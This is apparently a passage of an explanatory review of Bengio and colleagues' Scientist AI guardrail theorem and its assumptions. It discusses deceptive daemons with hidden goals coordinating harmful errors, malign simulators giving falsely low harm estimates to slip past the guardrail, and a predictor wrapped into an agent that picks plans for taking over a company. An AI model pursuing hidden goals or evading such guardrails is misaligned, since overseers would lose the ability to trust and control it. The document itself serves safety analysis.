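The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers first specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.)

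Now group all possible predictors into bands with roughly the same training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. Then at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The theorem holds because the dangerous fraction in each band starts at R or less and grows by a factor of at most C. It therefore never exceeds C × R in any band, and neither does the average over all the bands. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the bound is 1, so the theorem doesn't limit the chance.

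So nearly all of the safety argument is in the assumptions:

- **Training has no hidden pull towards danger.** C has to be small. Bengio and colleagues expect this because no part of the training signal rewards harmful effects, so any pull would have to come from an accidental correlation.
- **Dangerous predictors are rare.** R has to be tiny, even among predictors that are very accurate.
- **The ideal predictor is safe.** Using the exact posterior with the guardrail must not cause too much harm. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. A thousand answers that each add 0.01 to the log-odds would add 10 if their effects accumulated, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.
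- **The prior and the data are neutral.** Nobody has chosen them in order to make the posterior cause harm.

The separate argument that the predictor will be accurate also requires realizability, meaning that at least one of the candidate causal models is correct. Bengio and colleagues consider this plausible because the models can be programs of any length.

They say neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

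### Could one hidden goal coordinate the errors?

The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severely harming 100 healthy users would require it to miss the danger in 100 messages to each user. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

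Bengio and colleagues say that number is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume the mistakes are independent. But critics of predictors would dispute independence, because a daemon with one goal could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If one accurate network in a billion contained such a daemon, the dangerous fraction would be 10^(−9), however many mistakes the harm required. The theorem defines this fraction but doesn't estimate it, which leaves open the question Hubinger and Byrnes disagreed about, whether a deceptive network might be a simple solution.

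In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues argue in more detail that dangerous predictors are rare, because predictors with the same loss can differ in a huge number of ways. They note that the argument weakens if harmful errors happen to lie in directions that barely affect the loss. A daemon that is wrong only on a few important questions could make such errors. They reply that training must give real weight to questions about harm, so errors on those questions should affect the loss.

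They also hope that the Explainer will expose hidden goals. When the predictor reasons through explicit statements, an auditor can read them, and a chain of false statements should conflict with the predictor's other beliefs. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold what it knows but wouldn't lie. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) In the 2026 paper, they accept that this problem is only partly solved, because a network could contain beliefs that never appear in words.

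The ideal target could also be malign. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions, as the Solomonoff prior does. They argue that a posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without being one, and that if it gave such a model significant weight, it would predict more harm and the guardrail would withhold more answers. This works if the hypothesis describes the agent's plans accurately. The simulators in the malign-prior argument would instead supply a falsely low estimate of harm at the crucial moment. If their hypothesis had most of the weight, the theorem wouldn't reveal the problem, because it uses the same posterior to define which predictors are dangerous.

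### What if training stops short of the ideal?

Nobody can compute the exact posterior, so any real predictor will only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues are particularly concerned about confident mistakes, such as being more than 95% sure of something when the posterior gives it less than 90%. They prove that such mistakes become rare with enough training, but the proof assumes the predictor's answers converge to the posterior's on the questions people ask.

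Even then, a few confident mistakes can remain. They matter little if they fall on random questions, but much more if an attacker can search for them or if they affect the decisions with the highest stakes. Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and more refusals when the predictor is uncertain. They also argue that approximation errors alone don't give the predictor a reason to influence the world. That is a fair reply to the worry about hidden goals, but unintended mistakes can still cause accidents, which their theorem doesn't cover.

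Refusing to answer isn't always safe either. People could die if a system withholds a hurricane warning because the warning might cause a panic. The guardrail relies on refusal being the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where refusal is dangerous need a separate analysis.

So far there is little evidence on how this works in practice. Their paper reports no experiments, and in March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that testing of the individual components was still under way.

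### Who chooses the fixed point?

LawZero addresses self-fulfilling forecasts by separating prediction from the choice of what to announce. For each possible announcement q, the predictor estimates how likely the event would be if the system announced q. For the bank, these estimates give the whole response function. The surrounding code can then find the accurate announcements, which are 5%, about 42% and 99%, and choose one by a rule that people can inspect.

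The choice of rule can greatly change the outcome. Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which would be 5%. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences and picks the forecast that commits least about the future. If this means the most uncertain one, the announced forecast would be 42%, and the bank would be about eight times as likely to fail as with a forecast of 5%. Any rule that avoids such damage has to include somebody's judgement of what counts as harm.

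If no accurate announcement exists, the code can choose the one that comes closest, or stay silent.

All of this requires the predictor to know how people would react to forecasts that don't appear in its records. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. People's reactions in a harmless experiment may not show how they would react in a bank run, though, and Fornasiere and colleagues call the accuracy of these answers an open problem. The counterfactual oracle has an easier task because it only has to predict what happens when nobody reads its forecast, and its operators can check those predictions against what happens after an erasure.

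Several predictors could also react to each other, like the oracles that answered the same question in turn. Bengio and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Can someone turn it into an agent?

A predictor with no goals can still be part of a system that has goals. Suppose a user writes a program that generates 1,000 plans for taking over a company, uses the predictor to estimate each plan's chance of success, and carries out the plan with the highest estimate. The predictor only gives its best estimates, but the whole system is an agent with the user's goal, and better predictions make that agent more effective.

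The predictor could also become an imitation learner. Bengio and colleagues argue that an accurate Scientist AI would still contain the information needed to predict the next word of a text, so it would have all the expressive power of an ordinary language model. Someone who extracted those predictions could use them to imitate people, including people with bad intentions.

Their theorem explicitly excludes misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, allow only factual questions and forbid questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. A second copy of the system would filter out questions with dangerous answers. These rules could help with a public service, but they wouldn't restrain a developer who chose to ignore them or someone who had stolen the weights.

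Bengio and colleagues don't object to agents as such, but they want the goals to be in code that people can read rather than hidden in a network's weights, and they want the honest predictor to check each action. Bengio also believes the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

### Would it be useful enough?

The last objection is that a pure predictor would lose out to agents that can run experiments, search for information and learn from their mistakes. In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, two theories fit all past observations equally well. The Scientist AI averages their predictions and has no drive to run the experiment that would decide between them.

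Bengio and colleagues reply that the surrounding code can do this work. It can search databases or run simulations and give the results to the predictor, as long as training doesn't reward the predictor for steering the world through these tools. People can also ask which experiment would be most informative and carry it out. That would be enough for many scientific questions, but slower for work such as fixing software, where an agent may try hundreds of changes and learn from each result.

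Critics also worry that the Scientist AI will arrive too late, because the leading companies are improving their agents quickly and matching them is very expensive. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in April 2026, Bengio said that his approach only requires changing the training objective and the way developers process the data. If so, LawZero could use the same kinds of network and similar computing power to other developers. His paper makes a similar claim about cost, but describes it as an untested engineering requirement. LawZero would also have to train its model from random weights rather than convert one of the leading models of 2026.
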